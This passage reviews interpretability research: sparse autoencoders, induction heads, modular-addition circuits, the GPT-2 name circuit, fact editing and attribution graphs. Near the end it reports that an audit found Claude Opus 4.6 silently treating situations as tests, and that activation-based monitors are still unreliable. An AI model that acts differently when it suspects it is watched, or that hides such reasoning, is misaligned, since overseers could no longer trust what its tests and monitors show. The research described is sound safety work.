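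In 2025 the team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, but it still recommended them for exploring unexplained behaviour. For instance, the latents had helped reveal that harmful and harmless requests in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods without autoencoders could also detect such accidental patterns. They add in their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that classifiers built on latents did not consistently beat other methods in difficult conditions, where they might have been expected to help.

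Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such tests do not measure what sparse autoencoders are meant to do. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because limiting a classifier to a few concepts does not guarantee that it will work better on new data. Another commenter noted that a probe trained on labelled examples is the natural tool for finding a concept that people have defined. The model may use a slightly different concept of harm, and a latent could represent the model's concept accurately but score worse on the test.

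This is a good defence of latents as descriptions, but not as detectors of harmful requests. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counted against them, and that the decision also rested on failures at other tasks and on problems such as absorption. Another participant compared sparse autoencoders to clustering, which can suggest useful groupings without revealing a system's real parts. Marks had already been treating sparse autoencoders in much the same way.

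Marks thinks a fairer test would let people read the labels and decide which latents a classifier may use. In earlier work, Marks and co-workers removed gender-related latents from a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies, so that it would stop relying on gender. This required no examples that separated gender from profession, which a linear probe would have needed. Others later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

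## Step-by-step reconstructions of single mechanisms

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers choose one task, find the parts of the model that carry it out, and work out what each part passes to the next. Even a perfect list of the model's features would not explain this.

### Induction heads

Many language models contain attention heads that complete repeated sequences. Suppose a text includes "Orla Finch met Tom" and then "Orla" again. Predicting "Finch" takes two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, marks each position with the token (a word or word fragment) just before it.

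| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Orla | Finch | met | Tom | Orla |
| Mark | – | Orla | Finch | met | Tom |

At position 5, the induction head attends to positions whose mark matches the current token, "Orla". Position 2 matches, so the head copies the token there, "Finch", by raising its score as the next word. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones. A standard transformer needs at least two layers to carry it out, because the marks must be made in a layer before the induction head.

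In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined an induction head by this behaviour on repeated random sequences. They also proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large models by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, and measured it as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token.

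The evidence came from 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the drop in error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. A drop of 0.4 nats means that, on average, the model gave the correct 500th token about e^0.4 = 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th one. Models also began to make the mistakes expected of induction heads. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

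Other abilities might have formed at the same time as induction heads, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to let a single head use the previous token. With this change, one-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models without MLP blocks eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not remove induction heads from their largest models, and they rated the evidence there as correlational.

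In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the broader claim on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used a different measure, few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers a new question correctly after a prompt gives it ten worked examples of the task. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output seems to summarise the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples, then inserted the average into prompts where the examples' answers had been shuffled. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more likely.

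Some heads score well on both tests, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads lowered accuracy substantially. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Much of the conflict therefore came from using one name for the two abilities that these measures test. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, but the reverse never happened.

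How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on its design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly rely more on induction heads than an ordinary model does, though function-vector heads still matter more for few-shot accuracy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, but only four in models with a separate component for copying. The models with the separate component also copied better. The two-step copying rule has held, but the claim that it explains most in-context learning has held only for small models and for one of the two measures.

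### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and co-workers (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, then worked out its method from its weights and activations. The network represents each number as a point on each of several circles and adds by rotation.

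Take 80 + 50, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113. On the simplest circle, each step of one is 360/113 = 3.19 degrees, so 80 lies at 254.9 degrees and 50 at 159.3. Their sum is 414.2 degrees, one full turn plus 54.2, which is the position of 17. The network never handles the angles themselves. It has their sines and cosines, and it combines them with the identity

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* · cos *y* − sin *x* · sin *y*.

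Here that gives (−0.26)(−0.94) − (−0.97)(0.35) = 0.58, which matches the cosine of 54.2 degrees up to rounding. The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this position. The correct answer, 17, scores 1, but 18 scores 0.998, which is too close to distinguish reliably. On a circle where each step is 35 times as large, 17 and 18 are 111.5 degrees apart, so 18 scores −0.37. Adding the scores from about five such circles gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than the others.

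To test this account, Nanda and co-workers removed the circles they had identified, which ruined the network's answers. Removing the other frequencies did no harm. The account also explained an apparently sudden jump during training, when the network began to answer new sums correctly long after it had memorised its training sums. Measures based on the circles showed that the general method had been growing steadily before the jump.

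Later that year, Zhong and co-workers reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can use a different method. These networks average the two points instead of multiplying sines and cosines. The average of the points for 80 and 50 lies at 207.1 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 414.2 degrees again. But the average lies closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart on the circle. For 80 and 24, which are almost opposite each other, its distance from the centre is only 0.014, so the direction is barely usable and the network needs other circles to answer. A network's confidence should therefore depend on the difference between the two numbers if it uses this "pizza" method, but not if it uses the "clock" method. Zhong and co-workers found networks of both kinds and some that combined methods, and they could not tell which method a network used just from finding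 a circle in its activations.

McCracken and co-workers proposed a single account of both in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). In their view, each circle narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the circles together leave one. For instance, adding 42 moves a number 13 full turns plus 3.2 degrees around the circle with the larger steps, so 17 and 59 are almost indistinguishable there, but they are 134 degrees apart on the simplest circle. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders from several divisions can identify a number.

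The clock and the pizza can count as the same algorithm at this level, even though their individual operations differ. Hu and colleagues cite similar findings for language models, in which the algorithm stayed relatively consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the parts that carried it out changed. Whether a mechanism is universal thus depends partly on how abstractly we describe it, and a more abstract description is less useful for predicting what a particular intervention will do.

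### The GPT-2 circuit for names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and co-workers (2023) tried to reconstruct how a real language model, GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Their signal goes to inhibition heads, which make later "name mover" heads attend less to John. The name movers then attend mainly to Mary and copy that name to the output.

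The circuit also contains heads that lower the score of the right answer, for no obvious reason. It also has backup name movers that take over when an experimenter removes the main ones, which is an example of self-repair.

Wang and co-workers tested the circuit by switching off everything outside it. In the full model, the score for Mary exceeded the score for John by 3.56 on average, which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. With the circuit alone, the difference was about 3.1, or 87 per cent as large. They also tested whether the circuit was complete. If it contains everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two with similar scores. This was roughly true for randomly chosen heads, but a deliberate search found groups of heads for which the scores differed greatly, so the circuit was missing something relevant.

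The 87 per cent figure also depends on how the researchers switched off the heads outside the circuit. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. That average no longer shows who gave what to whom, but it keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Setting the outputs to zero would remove that too. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names once the rest of the network has signalled that a name comes next.

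Miller, Chughtai and Saunders re-scored this and other circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). The scores changed considerably with seemingly minor choices, such as whether to cut heads or the connections between them, and whether to replace activations with averages or with activations from another sentence, so a circuit's score is meaningful only together with the procedure that produced it.

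Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that causal analyses, like the labels of sparse autoencoders, can look plausible even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions responding to social emotions in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and checking whether the data could single out one explanation. The clock and pizza algorithms, for example, both give the right sums, so correct answers alone can't show which one a network uses.

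### Locating and editing facts

Meng, Bau and co-workers (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one location at a time. Restoring the MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, made "Seattle" much more likely again. Meng and co-workers concluded that these blocks store such facts. They then rewrote the weights of one block so that the model placed a landmark in a different city. These edits succeeded, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

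Hase, Bansal and co-workers (2023) tested that link in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing finds where a fact is, edits should work best in the layers where tracing has its strongest effect. Across many facts, they found almost no such relationship. The choice of layer strongly affected whether an edit worked, but knowing the tracing result for the particular fact barely improved predictions of success. Edits often succeeded in layers far from where tracing had located the fact. They also tried several other versions of the editing task, and found a clear relationship only in the one where the edit must make the model give the right answer despite the noise.

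The residual stream helps explain why an edit can work outside the block that supplied the answer. Suppose a middle block adds 3 points to the score of "Seattle". An editor could change the answer without touching that block, either by changing an earlier block so that the middle one receives a different input, or by making a later block add 6 points to "Paris". A successful edit shows that changing the edited block is enough to alter the output. Causal tracing may still describe how information about a subject moves through the model, but researchers can no longer treat it as a guide to where to edit.

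### The same tasks in other models

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared two families of language model by how concentrated their parts for handling copying, names and facts are. The table shows how many attention heads had to be removed, starting with the most important, before a model lost 80 per cent of its performance. The test used only facts that every model in the family could reproduce.

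| Model | Copying | Names | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | more than 20 | 5 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 2 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 3 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and concludes that many large models may be easier to study than researchers assume. But the sharing also affects the count, because one cut can disable six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 12 heads share two sets of keys and values, but only one in Pythia.

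In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first attention layer. Every later layer builds on that layer's output, so removing the head may damage the model's handling of text in general. The controls removed heads from other layers, so they cannot rule this out. The model families also differ in their training data, as Venkatesh acknowledges.

In Pythia-6.9B, four removals were enough on all the facts that the model knew, compared with 93 on the facts that all the Pythia models knew. This difference is a reason for caution about the word "circuit". Pythia-160M seems to have the attention half of the copying rule without the result it is supposed to produce. Its best head attended to the right earlier token with an average weight of 0.67, yet the model predicted repeated tokens worse than chance.

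### Attribution graphs

All these studies began with a task simple enough to test on hundreds of similar prompts. In March 2025 Anthropic published a more general method in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and applied it to its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To replace the model's MLP blocks, the researchers trained a network related to a sparse autoencoder, which computes the blocks' output from a large dictionary of features. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affects the others and the final answer. The result is an attribution graph, which they pruned, labelled and simplified by hand. To check it, they changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions.

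When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path places the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a final 5, only 95 fits. The features for last digits resemble the circular number codes with a period of ten found in other models. The "6 and 9" feature was also active where the text did not mention addition, such as when the model worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

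When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found no such procedure in the graph. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human-written explanations, and learned to do addition separately. This is good evidence that a model's account of its own method can be wrong. But the model answered this sum without writing out any steps, and a model that does write out the carrying may well use what it has written.

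In the rhyme case, the model had to follow a line ending in "grab it" with a line that rhymed. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The earlier words changed to suit the new ending, which is strong evidence that in this example the model had selected its rhyme before writing the line.

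Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The published cases are therefore selected successes. The graphs include error terms for what the dictionary misses, and they take the attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why a head attends where it does. The doubts about sparse autoencoders also apply to the features in these graphs.

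Graphs for single prompts are also hard to combine into a description of the whole model because, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, superposition in the residual stream can make the weights connect unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these connections went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A description based on the weights alone would therefore include many interactions that never happen. Turner and colleagues are studying these connections in a one-layer transformer, where they can measure each one's effect on the model's predictions.

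### Anthropic's change of aim

Jack Lindsey, who had led the second of the 2025 papers, announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how models work (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has grown. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written reasoning reveals less. Investigators also want to know why a model acted as it did in real incidents, such as attacks on other people's computer systems. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

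Much of Anthropic's new work translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

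These tools are one reason to keep looking for fuller explanations, because their training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation and doesn't directly reward it for being true. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, since one can reconstruct activations well while breaking them into the wrong parts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques. Researchers will have less to check such descriptions against if nobody develops methods that trace what a model computes.

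Developers also can't use a monitor to show that they have found every problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that they can discover jailbreaks only by trial and error, whereas the ability to look inside a model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. To support a claim about everything a model could do, they need a nearly complete account of its mechanisms.

Some researchers think such an account is more achievable than it seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Earlier work had found almost no easily interpretable units in the last layer of InceptionV1, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. In preliminary audits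 of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treated a unit's positive and negative activations as separate cases, about 90 per cent of the cases examined had one main job. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job. If the figures hold, researchers could study a model's own units without first building a dictionary, but they would still have to work out how those units combine, as Nanda and co-workers did for sums modulo 113.
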